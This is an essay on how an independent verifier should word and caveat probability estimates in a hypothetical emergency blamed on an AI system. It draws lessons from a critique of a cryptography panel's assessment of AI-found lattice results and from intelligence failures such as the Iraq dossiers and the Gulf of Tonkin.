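Advice could compromise the verifier's neutrality. If it recommends voting against the emergency powers, it becomes a participant in the dispute, and the government's supporters will suspect that it chose its probabilities to support its recommendation. WHO seems to have had a similar problem when it publicly praised China, partly to obtain more data. Adam Kamradt-Scott, a professor of global health, told Associated Press that WHO's continued defence of China had damaged its credibility. Advice, like praise, may leave readers wondering whether a statement is meant to inform them or to achieve something else.

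The other objection is that weighing these harms is a job for elected bodies. WHO has a stronger claim to give advice, because its member states agreed to a treaty, the International Health Regulations, that provides for its recommendations. People also broadly agree that they want fewer infections. Even so, WHO's advice involves choosing between competing interests. When its committee recommended against travel restrictions on 30 January 2020, it weighed the harm from disruption against the risk of spread. The panel criticised the regulations for emphasising "action that should not be taken" over action that should.

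A middle course is to publish the probability at which each measure would start to make sense and let legislators compare it with the finding. But a threshold such as 5% still depends on someone's judgement about harm, and stating it as a number could make that judgement look like a fact.

The verifier can avoid this by using the formula to calculate a threshold. At a probability *p*, a measure is worth taking if omitting it when the claim is true would do more than (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* times as much harm as taking it when the claim is false. At 12%, the threshold is 0.88 ÷ 0.12, or about seven times. It would be about ten times at 9%, and 2.6 times at 28%. The verifier could write: "At our estimate, a measure is justified only if wrongly omitting it would be at least seven times as harmful as wrongly taking it." The threshold depends only on the probability, and each legislator can decide which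 measures meet it.

Some legislators will find the ratio too abstract, especially for decree powers, whose harms are hard to compare with lost wages. The verifier would still influence the debate by choosing which measures to list, so it should include every measure the government or the opposition has formally proposed, along with any less harmful ones its own engineers can identify.

Low thresholds can also be abused. If a 5% chance of responsibility is enough to disconnect a company's AI system, a government could get a critic's system disconnected with a weakly supported accusation, then do it again the following month. Each disconnection might be justified on its own while the total harm became serious. Limiting how long a disconnection lasts and compensating operators whose systems turn out not to be responsible would reduce the incentive to make such accusations.

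The most reasonable policy is for the verifier to advise only on measures that are brief, impose little burden, are easy to reverse, and would be acceptable to legislators with almost any values. Preserving records qualifies, and so does disconnecting the accused system, unless the system is essential, as when hospitals depend on it. For the emergency powers, the verifier should publish the probability and the ratio but make no recommendation.

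Legislatures could make this easier by setting thresholds for standard measures before any emergency, when nobody knows which party will be in government or whose system will be blamed. Elected members would then make the value judgments, and the verifier would only have to report whether its estimate was above or below each threshold. The verifier would still have to resist pressure to change an estimate from 4% to 6%, which is another reason to publish the starting figures and the calculation.

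## Writing the statement

By hour 36 of the invented emergency, the verifier has its likelihoods, confidence ratings and advice. It must put them into one document that legislators can understand in the eight hours between publication and the vote, and that journalists can quote without distorting.

### The parts of a statement

A complete first statement has ten parts. The analytic standards from ODNI and PHIA already ask for most of them.

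| Part | American standard (ICD 203) | British standard (Common Analytical Standards) |
|---|---|---|
| The question answered | Be relevant to the customer | Address the question posed, and normally refer to the request |
| The main judgement | Put a clear main message up front | Best practice is a list of key judgements or a summary |
| Likelihood and confidence for each component | Explain both for major judgements | Use the Probability Yardstick and a method for rating confidence |
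| What is established, and by whom | Describe the sources, and separate information from judgement | Identify the most important sources, and cite the main evidence |
| What is assumed | State any assumption that a judgement hangs on, and what follows if it is wrong | Analysts "may" state such assumptions |
| Rival explanations | Identify and assess plausible ones | Evaluate them and keep a record |
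| Dissent | Tell customers about significant differences | Tell customers when organisations cannot agree |
| What would change the judgement | Identify signs to watch for | Identify signs, and ways to collect more information |
| What the statement does not cover | Identify critical gaps in information | Identify critical gaps in information |
| The time of the next update | No requirement | No requirement |

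ODNI lets analysts apply its standards in a way that suits a report's purpose and the time available. A verifier with 36 hours can therefore keep most parts to a sentence or two, but it shouldn't drop any.

Stating the question prevents readers from applying the answer to a different one. "Did an AI system stop the payments?" and "Did an AI system acting alone stop the payments?" sound alike, but if a gang used an AI system to stop them, the answer is yes to the first and no to the second.

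The verifier should follow the stricter American rules on assumptions and rival explanations. A British analyst can record the rejected explanations in a file for auditors, but legislators voting at hour 48 will never see that file.

Both standards' examples of dissent are disagreements between organisations, and the verifier is a single organisation. It should still publish a disagreement among its own analysts if the minority view would change which explanation ranks first. Publishing the disagreement gives each political side something to quote, but hiding it would make the ranking look more certain than it is. The verifier does not have to name the dissenter.

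Neither standard fully covers the limits of a statement. An information gap is something the analysts wanted to know about their question but could not find out. Readers also need to know which questions the analysts never examined.

### A real first assessment

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers presenting results in lattice cryptography that an unreleased version of its Claude model had found. Lattice cryptography protects data with mathematical problems that cryptographers expect to stay hard even for future quantum computers. NIST, the American standards agency, uses it in two important standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. One paper describes a new quantum attack on the type of problem behind both standards. According to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, the other three support the security of lattice systems.

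A new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), assessed the papers the same day in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG lists 21 members on its website, who serve in a personal capacity. Their task was easier than the verifier's because they were assessing a research result and not an emergency. No legislature was waiting for their assessment, and several members had received the results two weeks earlier, on 16 November.

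CIRG handled the wait before its assessment badly. Its website went up first, with a link marked "Forthcoming statement", while false rumours were spreading that AI had broken RSA, a widely used encryption method. Otto (2026) found in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that CIRG had not said whether its work was connected to AI, how it chose incidents or how it would publish. Steve Weis, an Anthropic employee, announced the group and then had to explain that it was independent and that the announcement was not a hint. CIRG may have promised to keep the results private until Anthropic published them, but one cryptographer, Nadim Kobeissi, still posted that there was a significant result and that it did not concern RSA. CIRG could have used a similar sentence, with a publication date, as a holding statement.

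The assessment begins well, since the word "Initial" in its title signals that readers should expect revisions. ODNI similarly requires analysts to say when they are covering a topic for the first time.

The opening sentence says that Anthropic shared its results with "several of us". CIRG did not say how many of its 21 members received them, whether the others had checked the work, or whether anyone disagreed. *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough* (Shao, 2026) reports that the researchers who received the results joined CIRG later, so Anthropic had in effect chosen some of its own reviewers. Some members had also helped to develop the mathematics behind the standards under attack. The people best able to judge a technical claim often have such connections, and disclosing them would have let readers take them into account.

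CIRG was careful to attribute the negative findings, writing that "Anthropic said it found no improvement" in attacks by ordinary computers, or in quantum attacks on lattices without special structure. It treated this, along with the supportive papers, as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. But it did not indicate how thorough Anthropic's search had been. It seems to have seen this problem, because it ended by urging AI companies to disclose what they tried and how much effort they spent. The attribution was also lost when Martin reported that the panel itself "found no quantum improvement" against the unstructured systems.

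CIRG put its main judgement in italics, but not until the fifth paragraph. "At present", it wrote, the attack on NIST's lattice standards needs "vastly more computation than the best previously known attacks". This sentence works well because the limits of time and scope are part of the claim, so anyone who quotes it in full quotes them too. In a supporting footnote, CIRG estimated that even on assumptions that favour the attacker, breaking the weakest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. It added that it had used AI models to help make the estimate.

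The assessment also explains why such an attack can be important despite being impractical. Each lattice in these standards is made of components of size *n*. For a fixed number of components, the attack takes roughly *n* to the power of log *n* steps, which grows much more slowly with *n* than cryptographers had expected. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding components, so their stronger versions don't give the attacker the advantage of a larger *n*.

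CIRG's predictions were vague. It expected improvements to the attack "in the near future", and called it a "key question" whether they would make the standards easier to break. PHIA asks for judgements to contain a hypothesis, a probability and a timeframe, but CIRG gave no probability for either development, and "near future" could mean a month or five years. What CIRG wrote is compatible with both a 1% and a 20% chance of a practical attack within ten years. A hospital that needs to keep its records secret for decades might wait if the chance were 1%, but pay for a second layer of protection if it were 20%.

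There is a decent defence for not giving a figure. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, a CIRG member, told Shao that cryptographers had only just started to understand the new ideas, and there is no obvious base rate for attacks that an AI model discovers. But CIRG could have given a wide range with low confidence, or said that its members could not agree on a figure. Readers would have learned more from either than from "a key question".

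The recommendations have their own heading, and they apply whatever the answer to the key question. Most importantly, CIRG advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. It also suggested choosing the highest security level that each application can support, combining systems built on different mathematics, and making individual systems easy to replace.

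CIRG left out two parts altogether. It did not say when it would report again or what result would change its judgement, such as an estimated cost below that of the older attacks.

### Why the limits needed a line of their own

Two days later, on 2 December, news of a different discovery made it important to know exactly what CIRG had assessed. The NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and told the operators of America's most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noted that it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's papers. They saw signs that the agencies might not have, since the NSA had referred to several companies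 and its guidance left the lattice standards unchanged.

Other coverage conflated the two discoveries. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, presented the NSA's warning as following from Anthropic's work on ML-KEM and ML-DSA. This implied that the NSA was hurrying people towards the standards that the new research had weakened. Hours earlier, Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, had reported British advice to keep to existing timetables. The British advice was about Anthropic's papers and the American warning was about something else, but a reader who saw both could reasonably have thought the two governments disagreed.

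The clarifications came slowly. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery related to other algorithms and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

The same day, NIST (2026) mentioned Anthropic and the NSA together in the first sentence of its statement, then said it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. A hurried reader could take that as reassurance about both discoveries. Soghoian (2026) pointed out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the statement did not seem to cover the private disclosures. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They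 said these weaknesses were "unrelated" to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

CIRG's assessment remained correct, but anyone who remembered it as "cryptographers say encryption is safe" had been misled. Its only statement of scope was in a footnote distinguishing Anthropic's attack from another recent attack on lattices. The assessment needed a broader statement in the main text, such as "We have assessed only Anthropic's four papers on lattices, and not RSA or any unpublished result."

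A line like that could reveal a second discovery if it appeared only when the writers knew of one, so every statement should include such a line. The verifier in the invented case should include one too. If a hospital network fails at hour 45, a sentence limiting the finding to the payment network will discourage people from applying the 12% to the hospital.

### The headline and first sentence

Most people will see only the headline and perhaps one sentence. CIRG's title gives its subject but no finding, so each editor had to supply one. Martin's headline was that the discovery "is not a threat", without CIRG's "at present". Readers of CBS News' *Anthropic says unreleased Claude models found theoretical way to crack internet encryption* would have been much more worried. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) was closer to the panel's view, and its headline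 continues with "not a reason to worry".

Vague verbs make the problem worse. According to the text quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the NSA said the discoveries "impact the security" of some cryptography, which could mean anything from a slight weakening to a complete break. Tangermann (2026), in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, interpreted this as a complete break. The headline also claims that the agency "Tells Everyone to Drop Compromised Systems", although in the quoted text the NSA addressed the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems.

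Keegan Ryan, who works for the security company Trail of Bits, shows a better way to begin. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) opens with the verdict that the new algorithms "do not break lattice-based cryptography". It soon gives advice for researchers, for organisations that use the standards and for everyone else. Asked whether the attack breaks the standards, Ryan answers "Not yet", which makes clear that the answer holds only for now.

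The verifier should write its own headline and put the most important number in it. Editors may change the headline, but a busy one will often use it as written. The first sentence should be accurate on its own, in case a newsreader reads only that. The verifier can check this by reading the sentence without the rest of the statement.

### The verifier's statement

The verifier publishes this at hour 40:

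> **Provisional finding: about a 12% chance that an AI system acting alone stopped card payments**
>
> There is about a 12% chance that an AI system acting without human direction stopped card payments, as the government announced. It is more likely that people stopped them deliberately (69%). This is our first finding, based on evidence we received by hour 36.

| Explanation | Likelihood | Range on reasonable assumptions | Confidence |
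|---|---|---|---|
| Attack directed by people | 43% (realistic possibility: about 40% to just under 50%) | 35–51% | Low |
| Staged by the government | 26% (unlikely: about 25–35%) | 12–42% | Low |
| Ordinary fault | 19% (highly unlikely: about 10–20%) | 14–24% | Moderate |
| AI system acting alone | 12% (highly unlikely: about 10–20%) | 9–28% | Moderate |

> The government gave us server logs in which the accused system appears to order the shutdown, but the telecoms operator's records show no traffic from that system. We assume these records would miss such traffic 20% of the time, which puts the chance that an AI system acted alone at 12%. If they would miss it 60% of the time, that chance is 28%. We have little basis for judging how often governments stage outages. One of our analysts thinks they do so more often than we assumed, and puts the chance of staging at 42%, higher than the chance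 of an attack. The hosting company may hold an earlier copy of the logs. The chance of staging would fall to about 2% if that copy matches the government's, and rise to about 77% if it does not. We have examined only the payment network, and have not established who any attackers were or whether the accused system is still running. We advise disconnecting that system from the network for seven days, which would do little harm if it is not the cause. We make no recommendation on the emergency powers. At 12%, they are justified only if wrongly refusing them would be at least seven times as harmful as wrongly granting them. We will report again in seven days, or at once if we find an immediate danger to the public.

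### Why the verifier chose these words

The statement opens with the government's claim rather than the leading explanation because legislators are voting on that claim. The headline includes "acting alone" because a shorter version, "12% chance that AI stopped payments", would be wrong. A gang may have used an AI system, and the verifier hasn't estimated how likely that is.

The second sentence gives the 69% figure because some readers would otherwise assume that if an AI system probably didn't act alone, the outage was probably an accident. It does this without accusing the government in the opening lines, where an accusation would distract readers from everything else. The likelihood of staging comes immediately afterwards in the table, beside its range and confidence rating. At 26%, staging is a minority possibility with low confidence, so "Verifier suspects government" would be a poor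 summary of it, though a critic could call this placement timid.

ODNI encourages analysts to use tables where they are clearer than prose. This one keeps likelihood and confidence in separate columns, in line with the rule against combining them in a sentence. It also separates two ranges that readers could easily confuse. The range in brackets defines the official term, while the next column shows how far the estimate moves when the verifier changes one assumption at a time. The second range can be wider than the first. If the verifier started with a 2% chance of staging instead of 5%, with an ordinary fault making up the difference, the chance of an attack would be 51%. If the verifier started with 10%, it would be 35%. The estimates for staging and an attack both have low confidence because both depend on the guess about staging.

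Every sentence about evidence begins with whoever supplied it. "Server logs show that the accused system ordered the shutdown" would omit that the logs came from the government, and would state as fact what they only appear to show.

The dissent adds 30 words and may attract more attention than it deserves. The statement includes it because the analyst's view would change the order of the explanations. If the analyst had put staging at 30%, the range in the table would have been enough.

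The verifier left out the starting probabilities and the calculation, which belong in an annex that it publishes at the same time. It also left out a thank-you to its staff, a history of the outage and assurances about how seriously it takes the matter, because none of these would help legislators decide in the eight hours they have.

### A bad version

A tired team might have published this instead:

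> **Investigation into suspected AI attack continues**
>
> Our experts are working around the clock to establish the facts of the suspected AI attack. The evidence is consistent with the involvement of an advanced AI system, which we cannot rule out. Server logs confirm that the system issued the shutdown commands. We have low confidence that the government probably did not stage the outage. We have found no evidence of damage to other networks. The authorities should take all necessary steps to protect the public. We will provide further information in due course.

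It is shorter, calmer and more like a typical official notice, but almost every line has a serious fault:

| Wording | Fault |
|---|---|
| "suspected AI attack" | Adopts the government's description in the headline and repeats it in the first sentence, without giving a finding |
| "consistent with", "cannot rule out" | True at 3% or 97%; the logs are equally consistent with staging |
| "Server logs confirm" | Hides who supplied the logs and treats them as genuine |
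| "low confidence that the government probably did not" | Mixes confidence with likelihood in one sentence |
| "no evidence of damage to other networks" | Nobody looked at other networks |
| "all necessary steps" | Gives no reason or limit, and sounds like support for the emergency powers |
| "in due course" | Lets the verifier delay its next report indefinitely |

An editor could fix most of these faults by changing a few words. The worst fault is that the bad version never mentions the telecoms operator's records. They are the only evidence the government could not have altered, and they cut the chance that an AI system acted alone from 32% to 12%. A legislator who read all of the bad version would still not know that there was independent evidence against the government's claim.

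## When decision-makers overstate or ignore hedged findings

In the invented case, the verifier publishes its statement at hour 40. An hour later the interior minister tells the legislature, "The independent verifier has examined the server logs, in which the AI system orders the shutdown." The verifier did examine the logs, but the minister leaves out the 12%, the telecoms operator's records, and the fact that the logs came from the government.

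Sometimes the doubts about a finding get lost between the investigators and the public because of poor wording. In other cases, leaders know about the doubts but are unwilling to act on them, and clearer wording might have changed little. Many real cases involve some of both.

Leaders misuse a finding when they misstate it, hide it from people who share the decision, or punish the people who wrote it. Acting against a finding isn't necessarily misuse, since a legislator can accept the 12% and still vote for the emergency powers.

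### How the American estimate on Iraq lost its caveats

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies issued two versions of their assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes. Members of Congress could read a classified National Intelligence Estimate. The public got a paper, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). In 2004 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence set the two side by side:

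| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" |
| Chemical stockpile | "We have little specific information", but probably 100 tons and possibly 500 | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| What the agencies could see | "We are seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts | "Baghdad hides large portions" of them |
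| Aluminium tubes | The Department of Energy thinks they are probably not for a nuclear programme | "Some believe" they are for conventional weapons |
| A new drone | Air Force intelligence doubts that its main purpose is to spread chemical or biological agents | "Most analysts" think it is probably for biological agents |
| Biological attack on the United States | Probable if Iraq feared for the regime's survival, or possibly for revenge | Iraq could deliver agents "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

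Three days after the public paper appeared, President Bush said in a speech that Iraq "possesses and produces chemical and biological weapons". Congress authorised the war later that week.

The official in charge of the public paper told the committee's staff that he had removed "we judge" and "we assess" for reasons of style. He didn't know whose name the paper would carry, so readers might not have known who "we" were. He also thought the heading "key judgments" made it obvious that everything below it was a judgement. But a 1998 public paper on the same subject had used "we" only once and still conveyed doubt with words such as "apparently" and "probably".

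Officials had a security reason for leaving out the names of the agencies that disagreed. If Iraq learned that an American agency thought the tubes were for rockets, it would know that rockets made a believable cover story. That worry is reasonable in general, but the public paper had already revealed that some American specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons. Leaving out the names mainly hid from American readers that the doubters included the government's own nuclear experts.

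The classified estimate's phrase "most agencies" was also misleading, because it included two agencies that collect intelligence but do not weigh all the sources against one another. The four agencies that did weigh them were evenly split on the tubes.

The classified version was also wrong. The agencies had "high confidence" that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, according to the declassified text reproduced in the Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) recounts the Senate committee's finding that the main judgements "either overstated, or were not supported by" the underlying reports. By July 2004 searchers had found none of the alleged weapons, according to PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004), apart from a few left over from before 1991. Readers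 of a faithful public version would have learned how thin the evidence was on several points and who disagreed, but they would still have read that Iraq had the weapons.

The timing suggests that the problem went beyond wording. The public paper was requested in May 2002, after a meeting at the White House, but senators did not ask for the estimate it supposedly summarised until September. Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, points to a draft of the paper from July.

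### Correcting a speech before its delivery

In February 2003 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented the American case to the UN Security Council. Analysts in the State Department's intelligence bureau had reviewed drafts in the days before, and the Senate committee printed their comments. The analysts marked claims page by page as "WEAK" and repeatedly added, "Draft states it as fact." On 3 February they reported that the new draft was "vastly improved" but raised some remaining problems. The drafters then fixed most, but not all, of these.

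Powell's speech two days later included several claims the analysts still objected to. Among them were the claim that Iraq was driving important files around in cars to hide them from inspectors and a report that a missile brigade was dispersing biological warheads, both of which the analysts had called "highly questionable". Powell also said that Iraq's tubes met a standard far above American requirements for comparable rockets, although the analysts had named an American rocket made of the same aluminium to similar tolerances.

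Verifiers are unlikely to get a much better chance than this to correct a leader. The reviewers were experts, they saw the text in advance, and the speaker was their own boss. They removed a lot of bad material but could not remove all of it. The review was private, so the Security Council heard none of their objections.

### The British dossier and the Butler Review

Britain published its own dossier on Iraq in September 2002. It drew on papers by the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which agrees assessments on behalf of the British agencies. In March the committee had described intelligence on Iraq's weapons as "sporadic and patchy". In August it wrote that it knew little about Iraq's chemical and biological work since late 1998. Prime Minister Tony Blair called the intelligence picture "extensive, detailed and authoritative" when he presented the dossier to Parliament.

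The Butler Review, an official inquiry that reported in 2004, found that the dossier's drafters had merged points and dropped caveats. Its main findings appear in the Iraq Inquiry's later *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*. Experienced readers of the JIC's papers would have seen the warnings about thin intelligence and allowed for them, but the public never saw those papers. Butler thought the dossier's introductory chapter on how intelligence works might have made matters worse, because readers could infer from its references to secrecy that there was firmer evidence behind the published claims.

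The most famous claim was that Iraq could use some of its chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The JIC had assessed that such munitions "could be" with military units and ready to fire in 20 to 45 minutes. The dossier did not specify the kind of weapon, and some newspapers took the claim as a threat to British bases in Cyprus. According to the Iraq Inquiry, defence intelligence analysts under Brian Jones had suggested introducing the claim with "intelligence suggests" instead of "we judge", though they had not asked for it to be removed. Their superiors did not act on the suggestion. After the war, British intelligence withdrew the report behind the claim, along with two other streams of reporting on Iraq's chemical and biological weapons.

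The Butler review judged that the dossier went to "(although not beyond) the outer limits" of the intelligence but did not accuse anyone of lying, and Blair told Parliament that the review supported an earlier finding of good faith, according to Hansard (2004). Butler also criticised the JIC's own assessments for leaning towards the worst case and giving too little thought to other explanations, so some of the error came before the public version, as in the United States.

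The dossier's most useful lesson for a verifier concerns its authorship. Ministers wanted to make a case for action. The JIC's chairman wanted to inform the public and did not think the dossier was making a case. The dossier combined both purposes under the committee's name, and readers gave the government's argument the credit they would have given an independent assessment. Butler concluded that this had placed "more weight" on the intelligence "than it could bear". The government promised to keep its own case separate from the JIC's assessment in future in its response, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005).

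### A report on Iran that both sides overstated

In November 2024 the governing Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, asked for an assessment of undeclared nuclear material in Iran. The IAEA responded on 31 May 2025 with *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which dealt largely with the past. Inspectors concluded that three sites had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. They reported "no credible indications" of a continuing one, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*.

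The same day, the office of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, responded that the report showed Iran was determined to complete a nuclear weapons programme. On 12 June the Board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and on 13 June Israel attacked.

Iran overstated the report in the other direction. The *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*, from Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna, said that the lack of evidence of military use "reaffirms the peaceful nature" of the programme. The inspectors had not found that either. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director, told its Board on 9 June that the agency could not provide assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful (IAEA, 2025). Iran had failed to answer questions, had cleaned up sites, and held more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

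After the attack, Grossi told CNN that the inspectors' report "could hardly be a basis for military action", according to *UN watchdog report 'hardly' justification for attack on Iran*. An Iranian spokesman accused him of concealing the truth in a report that Israel then used as a pretext, according to Okaz.

The report included the "no credible indications" finding, so the accusation of concealment is unfair. But Grossi left the finding out when he summarised the agency's conclusions for the Board on 9 June. Anyone relying on that summary would have heard about the old programme, the missing answers and the uranium, but not the sentence that most directly addressed whether Iran was building a bomb. Putting that sentence first would have made the report harder to misquote, though it might not have stopped the attack.

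Grossi's later wording also varied more than it should have:

| When | Grossi's wording | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June 2025 | The agency "could not affirm" any systematic effort to make a weapon | Ukrainian News' *IAEA does not believe Iran was trying to build nuclear weapons* |
| 22 October 2025 | "No evidence" that Iran seeks a weapon | Iran International's *IAEA chief says Iran uranium enough for ten bombs* (2025) |
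| 30 October 2025 | "There is no nuclear weapon program because we have been inspecting" | Rudaw |
| After the strikes | "We cannot have evidence" without access | Israel National News |

"Could not affirm" leaves open whether Iran had a nuclear weapon program, while "there is no nuclear weapon program" rules one out. Grossi's wording varied partly because interviewers asked him different questions, but the variation lets each side quote the version it prefers. Nothing since has settled what Iran intended. The May 2025 finding is therefore best read as written, as a report of what inspectors with incomplete access had not found.

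### The Gulf of Tonkin, August 1964

On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese boats attacked an American destroyer, the *Maddox*, in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later the *Maddox* and a second destroyer reported another attack. Captain John Herrick, the patrol's commander, soon had doubts. In a cable that reached Washington early in the afternoon of 4 August, he blamed freak weather and an overeager sonar crew for many of the reports, noted that nobody on the *Maddox* had seen an enemy boat, and wrote, "Suggest complete evaluation before any further action taken."

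About ten hours later President Johnson announced on television that the enemy had attacked again and that American forces were striking back. On 7 August Congress authorised him to use armed force in south-east Asia, by 416 votes to none in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate.

The second attack almost certainly never happened. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, reached that conclusion in an internal study that the agency released in 2005. He found that the agency's staff had misread intercepted messages and then passed on only the small share that supported the claim of an attack. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary in 1964, eventually accepted that the attack had not happened.

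Johnson's advisers did follow up on Herrick's report. McNamara asked the Pacific commander to check it, and Herrick himself cabled that he was certain the original ambush was real, although the details were confusing. The intercepts also looked like independent confirmation. But nobody carried out the evaluation Herrick had asked for, which would have included a daylight search by aircraft. Delaying the retaliation by a day to do this would have been very valuable and done little harm.

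### The inspectors' report of March 2003

On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then director of the IAEA, told the Security Council that inspectors had found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He said this finding was based on 218 inspections at 141 sites. He also reported that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic, and that the disputed tubes were probably not for enriching uranium.

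This was a good "no evidence" statement because it was public, it was limited to what the agency had found "to date", and listeners could judge how thorough the search had been. Nine days later, in the week the invasion began, Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong and that the agency had consistently underestimated Iraq.

Cheney's argument had some basis, since inspectors had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. But it relied on the agency's record from twelve years earlier and did not address the forged documents or the recent inspections. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which led the search for weapons after the invasion, reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. The UK Government quoted Butler's conclusion that the international inspectors "appear to have been more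 effective than was realised at the time".

British analysts could have helped by reconsidering their own view of Iraq's nuclear programme, but the Joint Intelligence Committee prepared no new assessment of it between the dossier and the war, despite what the inspectors were reporting.

### Two American assessments in 2025

In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law, to deport alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. The law applies to a war, invasion or "predatory incursion" by a foreign nation or government. The proclamation therefore stated that the gang was acting "at the direction, clandestine or otherwise" of Venezuela's government, then led by Nicolás Maduro.

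A National Intelligence Council memorandum dated 7 April contradicted this. The council judged that the Maduro government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and "is not directing" its operations in the United States. FBI analysts partly dissented, because they thought some Venezuelan officials helped gang members to migrate. According to emails published by the New York Times, the acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, asked for the draft to be rewritten so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or the president. The final memorandum kept the main judgement.

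The memorandum became public in early May through a freedom of information request. About a week later Gabbard removed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said it was ending the politicisation of intelligence and did not give the memorandum as the reason, so the connection is an inference, though a strong one. No public inquiry had tested the memorandum's judgement before the removals. The case shows what may happen to analysts whose finding removes the legal basis for a policy, but it cannot show that these analysts were right about Venezuela.

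On 22 June 2025 American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Trump announced that the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's enrichment facilities. Two days later journalists reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated, in a preliminary assessment and with low confidence, that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by only a few months. The White House called the assessment "flat-out wrong", and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, cited the low confidence as a reason to discount it. In August Hegseth dismissed the agency's director, Jeffrey Kruse, without giving a detailed reason.

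An honest confidence rating was used against the people who gave it. Low confidence was correct two days after the bombing, because nobody had inspected the sites. The claim of obliteration deserved equally low confidence, but it carried no rating.

Later evidence does not fully support either account. Grossi said in November 2025 that the strikes had "severely damaged" the programme but that Iran still had the knowledge and material for a few weapons (Iran International, *IAEA chief says Iran still capable of building nuclear weapons*, 2025). Inspectors had sealed about 440 kilograms of enriched uranium on their last visit before the strikes, and they were still waiting to check it in April 2026 (UN Geneva, 2026). By June 2026, the United States and Israel had fought Iran for another three months, and the agency's assessment of the nuclear programme had hardly changed (The Korea Times, *IAEA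 finds little change in Iran nuclear program after war*, 2026).

In October 2026 Grossi said there was no evidence that Iran had repaired the damaged sites, according to the Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). This doesn't prove that the DIA was too pessimistic, because the agency had estimated how quickly Iran could recover. Iran may not have tried, or may have worked somewhere that inspectors can't go. The claim that the sites were "obliterated" is harder to defend because it left out the uranium.

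### Had the leaders already decided?

Wording can only influence people who are still making up their minds. In most of these cases there are signs that the leaders had committed themselves before they saw the finding, or before anyone had written it:

| Case | Did the leaders have the doubts? | Sign of an earlier commitment |
|---|---|---|
| American estimate, 2002 | Yes, in the classified version | In August 2002 Cheney said there was "no doubt" that Iraq had such weapons |
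| British dossier, 2002 | Yes, in the JIC's papers | Ministers wanted a document that made a case |
| IAEA on Iran, 2025 | Yes, in the report | Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations for an attack in November 2024 |
| Gulf of Tonkin, 1964 | Yes, within hours | Officials had drafted a congressional resolution that spring |
| IAEA on Iraq, 2003 | Yes, in public | In July 2002 Britain's intelligence chief reported that Washington saw war as inevitable |
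| Venezuela memorandum, 2025 | Yes | The proclamation came three weeks before the memorandum |
| Strikes on Iran, 2025 | Yes | Trump announced the result on the night of the attack |

These signs differ in strength. A draft resolution may be ordinary contingency planning, and a government can order preparations for a war it never starts. The Venezuelan and Iranian cases of 2025 are clearer because the analysts contradicted something the president had already said publicly, so he would have had to admit a mistake to accept their finding.

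People remember these cases because something went wrong, and nobody holds an inquiry when a cautious finding prevents a war. The cases therefore probably make leaders look less open to doubt than they are. In 2007, for example, President Bush took low confidence seriously when he decided not to bomb the Syrian reactor.

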